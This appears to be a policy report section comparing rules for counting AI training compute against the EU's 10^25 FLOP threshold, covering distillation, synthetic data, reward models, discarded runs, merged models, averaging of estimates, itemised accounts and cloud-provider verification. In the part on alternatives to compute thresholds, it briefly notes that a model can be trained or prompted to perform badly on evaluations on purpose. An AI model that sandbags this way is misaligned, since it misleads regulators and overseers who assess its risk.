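The amount of computation that synthetic data adds varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for phi-4, which was trained largely on synthetic text, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, the same ratio as in the invented project. Epoch calls this a relatively extreme case. Morrison and colleagues report that generating data for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million chip-hours on an older, slower kind of chip and caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs combined. The Allen Institute publishes its training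 data, so the Commission's exception would remove most or all of this computation from the total.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that phi-4's developer didn't own, wrote some of phi-4's training text. A developer in this position may not know how many parameters the other company's model has, or how many samples a supplier threw away before selling the rest. The European Commission's consultation draft allowed reasonable estimates in such cases, as long as the developer documented them. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from what the developer paid and the market price of compute.

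Casper and colleagues also point out that generating data with models takes a lot of computation but is cheap compared with paying people to write it, which takes none. A rule that counts the computation used to generate synthetic data therefore gives developers near a threshold a reason to hire human writers. Casper and colleagues see this as an argument for a separate cost threshold.

Published estimates don't follow the EU's rule on which computation to count. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation, so its figure for a model can be below 10²⁵ FLOP when the developer's cumulative total is above it.

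### Teachers

Training the teacher is by far the largest item in the invented project, at 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only Casper and colleagues count it. They worry about what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a very large model, keeps it private and uses it to teach a much smaller one. The small model can be almost as good, but counting only its own training gives a low total.

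DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Adding the teacher's training compute would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as large. Leading developers routinely use distillation. Meta, for instance, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with the help of a larger model called Behemoth.

Casper and colleagues give a weaker example. They point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, while the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so most of R1's training compute was V3's own pre-training, which V3's total already includes. Only the reinforcement learning on top would be new. If that took one fifth as much compute as pre-training, it would raise V3's total from about 3.3 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the EU's threshold.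 The example shows that any standard would need to count each operation only once.

Erben and colleagues argue against counting a teacher's training compute in the student's total because, even with complete records, they see no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into a share of the teacher's FLOP. A student trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whose teacher took 20 × 10²⁴, is unlikely to be as capable as a model trained directly with 28 × 10²⁴. But it is probably more capable than an ordinary model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, and a total that excludes the teacher doesn't reflect this. If regulators want to use the total to identify capable models, leaving teachers out seems a more dangerous mistake than counting them in full.

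Casper and colleagues also don't resolve how to count a teacher shared by several students. If one teacher trains five students, their principle seems to add the full 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the teacher's training to each student's total. Dividing it by five would be fairer, but then every additional student would lower the others' totals. When a developer pays to use another company's model as a teacher, Casper and colleagues would count the computation that produced the purchased answers, but they don't say whether to count the model's training too. If that training doesn't count, the invented project's total would fall from 34.3 to 14.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP only because another company owned the teacher.

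Casper and colleagues cite the European Commission as agreeing with them on whether to count the training compute of a teacher model used in distillation, but they were comparing their principles with the Commission's consultation draft. The final guidelines explicitly allow developers to leave that compute out, and the Commission gives no reason.

Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run a teacher (its forward passes) if it supplies "soft labels", meaning its probabilities for every possible next token, but not if it supplies ordinary text. The teacher in the invented project supplied text, so they leave out the 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to run it. If the same compute had been used to produce soft labels, their total would have been 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the Commission's and above the threshold.

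That distinction doesn't follow well from Erben and colleagues' own test, which is whether a computation depends on the model's current state. A teacher that has finished training gives the same probabilities for a given text whatever state the student is in, and a developer can store them and train a second student on them. By that test, soft labels for a fixed text should be left out too. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that need more work.

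### Reward models and preference tuning

In the invented project, a simple program scored the model's attempts. Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers use a reward model, a second model trained to judge the quality of an attempt. Epoch AI argues that the quality of this feedback directly determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. It notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

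The Commission leaves out the computation used to train reward models. It doesn't mention the computation used to run them, which can easily be the larger amount. Reading a token takes the same forward pass as writing one. If a reward model with 100 billion parameters had read all 4 trillion tokens of rollouts, it would have performed

2 × 100 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹² = 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is as much as the rollouts themselves. Under the Commission's general principle this should count, since the scores determine what the model learns.

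Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run a reward model but not the compute used to train it. However, if a method trains two models against each other, so that each improves because of the other, they count the training of both. This could conflict with the Commission's treatment of value functions, which are models that predict how well an attempt will turn out. Developers often train them alongside the main model, on the main model's attempts. The Commission explicitly excludes value functions, but by Erben and colleagues' reasoning about paired models, value functions should probably count. A value function as large as the main model would add about as much compute as the main model's own updates, or 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the invented project.

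Sometimes the choice of what to count barely changes the total. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 405B partly by preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to produce the better one in each pair. Several models wrote the answers, including an earlier stage of Tülu itself, and another model graded them. Erben and colleagues exclude the writing and grading because other developers could reuse the results, though their test is hard to apply to Tülu's own answers, which arguably depend on its current state. The part they count took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the compute used to pre-train the underlying Llama model. Even if the writing and grading took a hundred times more than that, including them would change the second significant figure of the total by at most one.

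Preference tuning raised Tülu's average score from 58.2 to 61.2, a small gain but a large one for 0.001% of the compute. Erben and colleagues take this as a warning that a technique that uses little compute can still matter for risk. They would let regulators demand a full account of any technique that worries them, regardless of how much compute it uses.

### Discarded branches and recomputation

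The Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all leave out abandoned versions of a model. The Forum reasons that no information from them goes directly into the final model. Erben and colleagues compare abandoned versions to published research, which also helps later developers, although nobody adds its compute to their models. The Commission words its exception more carefully than the Forum. It excludes computation that helped only through lessons people learned from it, so if an abandoned version also wrote some of the training data, its forward passes would still count.

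Casper and colleagues disagree because they expect developers to take advantage of any exclusion. A company could describe much of its work as a branch it later dropped, and outsiders could not easily check this.

One abandoned branch of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP hardly affects the hypothetical project's largest total, but real projects abandon far more. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings used 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, excluding data generation. The share was lowest for pre-training, at 68.5%, and above 91% for every stage of post-training. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up 10 to 23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies.

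If the invented project had the same ratio of development to final training as Olmo 3, its development would have used about 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues' total would then be about 69 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with more than half from experiments. Such a total is a reasonable measure of a company's resources but a much less useful measure of one model, because a careful developer that tested many ideas would look more dangerous than a lucky one that got the same model on its first attempt.

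Each model's share of the experimental computation would also be hard to work out, because Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, each with an instruction-following and a reasoning version, and many of the experiments served all four models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable when a company's research feeds into several models, and rely on detailed reports to keep developers honest about it.

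Recomputation is the other item that only Casper and colleagues include. The Forum leaves it out because the repeated operations save memory and don't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues count the operations the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero. By their count, the invented model is far above the EU's threshold with or without recomputation. But adding recomputation to Erben and colleagues' total would raise it from 8.6 to 11.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the threshold, so the model's legal status would depend on how much memory the chips had.

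### Merged models and borrowed weights

Developers sometimes make one model out of several, most simply by averaging their parameters. Suppose a base model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The developer makes two copies, trains one further on computer code and the other on medical text, using 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each, and merges them. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add the two further training runs, for a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up the full history of each copy would give 16 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would count the base twice.

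The Commission tells developers who combine models' weights to include the compute used to train those weights. It doesn't say whether to count the training of a shared base model once or once for each model built from it. Counting it once is surely the sensible reading, since the computation happened only once, but the two readings give totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

The Forum looks at whether the parts were trained together. If a developer joins several separately trained models and then trains the result, all of their computation counts toward the total. Each model has its own total if the system only passes requests between them, as with a chat model and a separate safety filter. The Forum has no rule for models that are simply averaged with no further training.

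The differences are much larger when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. Adding up ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵, because combining models mostly brings together abilities they already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide computation by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they knew of no one doing so. The Commission counts all the parts, which closes that loophole but may well overstate what the combined model can do.

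A developer can also start from another developer's model. The models in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on AI for legal and other professional work, started from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Casper and colleagues would leave out the original training, as they do for other free resources, and count only what the new developer added. This is a problem when the downloaded model is already above the threshold, because a company could add 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and report only the 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues mention a possible solution from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill had a separate threshold for further work on a model it already covered. The EU's test for companies that modify another developer's model serves a similar purpose by comparing the new training with a third of the original.

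### Training that only makes a model safer

Casper and colleagues count more computation than anyone else, but they exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for dangers to national security. They argue that counting this work would give a developer close to a threshold a reason to do less of it.

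Erben and colleagues considered an exemption for safety work and rejected it. They think safety techniques are often hard to distinguish from capability techniques and can also make a model more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions helps it respect a prohibition but also makes it more useful for everything else. Casper and colleagues, who are aware of this problem, would allow the exemption only for work with no side effect on capabilities, and would require a justification that an auditor could check.

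The Commission's rules would count some safety work but not all of it, perhaps unintentionally. They exclude evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because these only diagnose problems. They don't exempt safety training, which would count under the rule that includes all parameter updates.

Most safety work is probably too small for the exemption to matter much. If the invented project's developer had used a model with a billion parameters to screen all 12 trillion tokens for harmful material, it would have taken

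2 × 10⁹ × 12 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

or 0.3% of pre-training. Few developers would skip a useful filter to save 0.3%.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach good behaviour and new skills at the same time, so they could abuse an exemption for safety training. If the Commission adopted the exemption and the developer described half of its reinforcement learning updates and rollouts as safety training, the cumulative total would fall from 10.4 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. An auditor would then have to decide which parts of the training had made the model safer.

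## What a shared measurement standard would need to settle

The invented project's totals ranged from 7.8 to 34.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP even though its developer had perfect records. Real developers also count in different ways and publish very little. Several groups have proposed addressing these problems by reporting two estimates for every model, keeping itemised accounts, or having cloud providers confirm how many chip-hours a developer used.

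### Why there is no common method

*Please Report Your Compute* found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report compute but usually accepted a description of the hardware and training setup. The article says that hardware and training time are not an acceptable substitute for FLOP, and that authors should also give the number format.

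Companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet. In 2025, Erben and colleagues noted that among the developers of specialised reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base much of their advice to the European Commission on limited data and informal talks with company employees. They added that developers who publish a compute total often don't say how they estimated it. Little had changed by December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that AI companies rarely share even their pre-training losses. Anthropic's statement about compute that week gave only an upper limit.

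A compute total can give away more than it seems to. Suppose a competitor has guessed from a model's price that it has 450 billion active parameters. If the developer then publishes a pre-training total of 0.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the competitor can work out the amount of training text:

0.73 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 27 trillion tokens

Erben and colleagues expect developers to guard the inputs to the calculation, such as a model's design and the size of its dataset, more closely than their utilisation.

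Training methods also change faster than anyone can write rules for them. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before DeepSeek-R1 showed how much compute could go into post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developer used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Compute-counting rules written for synthetic text don't clearly cover these environments. Some developers may also move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model and no run has a clear beginning or end.

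### Reporting two estimates and averaging them

Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate each model's compute from its design and again from its hardware, report both figures, and compare the average with the legal threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, and the annex, which is meant as model guidance for regulators, uses the harmonic mean. Take two estimates that differ by 1.4, the average factor in their sample:

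| Average of 0.85 and 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculation | Result (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | √(0.85 × 1.19) | 1.006 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/0.85 + 1/1.19) | 0.992 |

The model is above the EU's threshold using the main text's calculation and below it using the annex's. The discrepancy is probably a mistake in the annex, since only the main text gives reasons for its choice. It uses the geometric mean because that suits figures that differ by a ratio and favours neither method.

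The harmonic mean would also be easier to exploit than the geometric mean, because it can never reach twice the lower estimate. A developer that could defend a design-based count of 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay below 10²⁵ however high its hardware-based estimate was. With a hardware-based estimate of 5 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean would be 0.91 × 10²⁵ and the geometric mean 1.6 × 10²⁵. The regulator ought to question a tenfold gap like this whichever average it uses, but the study's example of an implausible gap is more than tenfold.

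It's doubtful that anyone should average the two figures. According to the study, taking the geometric mean reduces the typical difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18, but 1.18 is only the factor between the mean and each estimate, and doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth. If one estimate is good and the other poor, their average is worse than the good one. For the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, the design-based count was about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, while chip-hours with an assumed utilisation of 20% gave 7 × 10²². Their geometric mean is 1.8 × 10²², nearly four times the design-based count, which is the better estimate.

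The two methods may cover different work. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the invented project took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the same chips also generated its synthetic data and trained its abandoned version, the hardware-based figure would be 11.9 × 10²⁴ and the geometric mean of the two figures 10.1 × 10²⁴. The model would then exceed the EU's threshold because of computation that those rules exclude. A developer could avoid this by running the excluded work on separate chips, though Erben and colleagues warn that splitting a cluster can slow communication between its parts.

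Reporting both figures without averaging them seems more useful. This would add little work for developers, since Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute spending and efficiency carefully already. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for a whole cluster instead of logs for each chip, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The regulator would learn the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the chip-hours and the utilisation, and could ask about any large gap between the two figures. It could also make a third estimate from the electricity used.

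None of this would catch a developer who lied consistently. One that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report half its true token count and half its true utilisation, and the two estimates would agree at 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents can't rule out fraud and that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

### Itemised accounts

Casper and colleagues take financial accounting as their model. Companies regularly send records to bodies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which helps officials find problems and gives the companies a reason to be careful in the first place. AI developers would similarly write an auditable report with an entry for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would have six parts. For the invented project's synthetic data, it might look like this:

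| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | A private teacher model wrote 3 trillion tokens, from which the developer selected training text |
| Reliance on open resources | None |
| Done only to reduce risk? | No |
| Estimates used | Utilisation of 20% and $2 per H100-hour, for the cost only |
| Calculation | 2 × 300 billion parameters × 3 trillion tokens |
| Compute and cost | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about $5 million |

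A regulator with such a report could apply any of the competing inclusion rules by choosing which entries to add up. It could also see what a developer had left out and why, which a single total doesn't show. Where exact figures don't exist, Casper and colleagues would accept estimates like the "fair value" ones accountants make for assets with no clear price.

The drawbacks they mention are the burden on developers and the risk of sharing sensitive information. The second is serious. In a single line, the sample entry discloses the size of a model that the developer has kept private, how much text that model wrote, and how selective the developer was. Dozens of such entries would show how to build the model, and a leak from the regulator could do the developer real damage.

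Auditors who work inside the company could reduce that risk, because the detailed records could stay there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor, among other things, how the company allocates its compute. Such an arrangement could also support itemised accounts for individual models, although so far it depends on what each company agrees to.

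*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes company-wide compute accounts to verify that a company has slowed down its research. Each company would log every job on its chips, whether for research, for customers or for monitoring its models. One sample entry lists 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips for research and development. The company would weight the hours by type of chip and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

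Such a log would show when a company moved its chips from research to serving customers. It would not give a model's training compute, because converting chip-hours to FLOP also requires a utilisation figure. The 6% therefore isn't comparable with the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines.

### Confirmation by cloud providers

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already records how many it used and for how long, for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues discuss having providers pass these records to regulators, who could compare them with the developer's report. Renting tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks would itself be good evidence of a large training run. Data on the traffic between chips could help distinguish training from other work.

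The bill sets an upper limit. At full 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a developer needs at least

10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

to reach the EU's threshold, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A smaller bill would clear the developer, provided it had no other chips.

A larger bill is much less conclusive. Suppose a cloud provider confirms that a developer rented 10,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 14.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reports 0.9 × 10²⁵, the implied utilisation is 18%. That is low but possible, since Beam's pre-training averaged the same. The developer could also say, perhaps truthfully, that half the hours went into experiments. The provider can confirm the number of chips and the rental time, but the uncertainty is in the utilisation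 and the share of hours spent on the training run.

Under this proposal, developers would have to do little beyond giving permission to share the data. Most of the burden would fall on cloud providers, who may refuse in order to protect their customers' confidentiality. The EU would also have trouble compelling them, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its provider for the data as proof of compliance. That would suit honest developers near a threshold, but a dishonest one could split its training between several providers, and a company that owns its data centres would be confirming its own figures.

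Chips that log their own activity would give much stronger evidence. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal in which inspectors would regularly read these logs and governments would track where the chips went. The technology did not yet exist in 2025, and the scheme would need chip makers and governments around the world to cooperate.

### What standards bodies have done

In mid-2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two open sets of guidelines for counting AI compute, the Frontier Model Forum's brief and the Commission's consultation draft. Neither was written by an organisation that usually sets formal standards, such as ISO and the IEC internationally, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States.

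A formal body may have begun work since then, but the main laws don't rely on one. In practice, the Commission's guidelines come closest to a common standard because an enforcement agency backs them.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that compute thresholds can't achieve their aim without clear standards for measuring and reporting compute. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish approved estimation methods, acceptable margins of error and documentation templates. They also suggest that officials revise the thresholds and standards every three to six months, much faster than international standards bodies normally work. A formal standard might therefore work best if it fixed the units and arithmetic, which change slowly, and left regulators to list the activities whose compute counts.

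### The objection that compute is a weakening proxy

Counting compute more accurately would be of limited use if the count no longer indicated what a model can do. Hooker made this case in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024). In Erben and colleagues' summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Hooker also argues that compute thresholds lack a clear scientific basis, ignore data quality, and will soon be out of date if they are fixed numbers.

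Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that answered 45% of the questions in a school mathematics test correctly. Fine-tuning it on good synthetic data raised the score to 68% and took about 2% as much compute as its original training. The gain was narrow, since small models seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones, but an operation count would barely reflect it.

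Epoch AI developed the objection in 2025, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. (o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training doesn't account for the whole gain.)

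A measurement standard can't correct for this. If pre-training took 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reasoning training added 10%, a perfect count would be 0.88 × 10²⁵, still below the EU's threshold. Giving reasoning operations a higher weight would require knowing how much each one contributes, which Epoch AI says is poorly understood. The contribution also depends on how good the base model is.

Distillation, by contrast, is partly an accounting problem. A standard could require developers to report the teacher's compute, even if nobody knows how much of it to credit to the student. No count of training compute can capture the gains from tools, which a customer can add years after the developer has reported its total. OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better when it can use tools, although its parameters stay the same, and Claude Code makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting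 them to other software.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

### The reply that compute is only a first filter

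Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter, not as a measure of risk, and then basing the developer's obligations on closer testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls compute one of several possible triggers for evaluating a model directly, and would prefer thresholds based on capabilities once those are mature enough. Epoch AI accepts much of this, but expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

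The alternatives to counting FLOP also have problems. Benchmark scores measure capabilities more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which Kaplan calls an excellent research tool, but this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Cost is no easier to determine. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million, whereas assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation gives $14 million. Computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed cost threshold would correspond to more FLOP every year.

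Treating compute as a first filter is a good answer to complaints that it flags harmless models, because testing can clear them. It is a weaker answer when the filter misses a dangerous model, because then nobody examines that model more closely. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but the Commission first has to notice the model some other way.

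How often a compute filter misses depends on its threshold. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would include too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. That advice looks much worse after Anthropic's disclosure, because the higher threshold would have missed most of the company's 2026 models. At 10²⁵, compute is still a reasonable first filter, but regulators would have to test more models, which takes staff and time.

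### What a standard could end, and what depends on the purpose

Many disputes over counting are about conventions, and almost any convention would work if everyone used it. A standard could count a multiply-add as two operations, exclude sparsity from peak speed, define utilisation as MFU, and count attention only for the pairs of tokens the model uses. It could also require the number format next to every hardware-based figure. These rules would remove several errors of a factor of two or more without anyone having to reveal anything new.

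Other disputes would survive, because people want the count for different things. The table shows what would make sense for four uses.

| Use of the count | Abandoned versions | Training a teacher | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a scaling law | leave out | leave out | leave out |
| Choosing models to test for danger | leave out | count at least part | leave out |
| Comparing companies' resources | count | count | count |
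| Estimating electricity use | count | count | count |

Which compute to count depends on what the measurement is for. A researcher fitting a scaling law wants to know what one training run achieved, so including failed runs would distort the result. For estimating electricity use, failed runs matter as much as the successful one. When a model is distilled from another, a regulator looking for dangerous models has reason to count the teacher model's compute as well, because the student may have inherited much of the teacher's ability. Engineers cannot choose between these uses, so the people who write a law have to state what they want the number for.

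More precise counting doesn't help regulators choose the level of a threshold, which depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want early warning from the first models to reach a new scale, or coverage of every model with a given capability. They favour early warning and would aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as training runs grow. Covering every model with a given capability would instead mean lowering it as methods improve.

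A standard could still make the disagreements easier to handle by having developers measure each activity in the same way and list it separately. Each law would then specify which entries to add. The hypothetical project would have one set of measurements and several totals, each labeled with the activities it includes.

The rules would also need dated versions. A large training run takes months, so if officials revised the list of counted activities every quarter, the list could change during a run. A developer that had planned for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might find that the compute used to generate its synthetic data now counted and that its model was over the threshold. Fixing the applicable version when the main run begins would prevent this. With itemised records, the developer could also recalculate its total under the new rules without measuring anything again.
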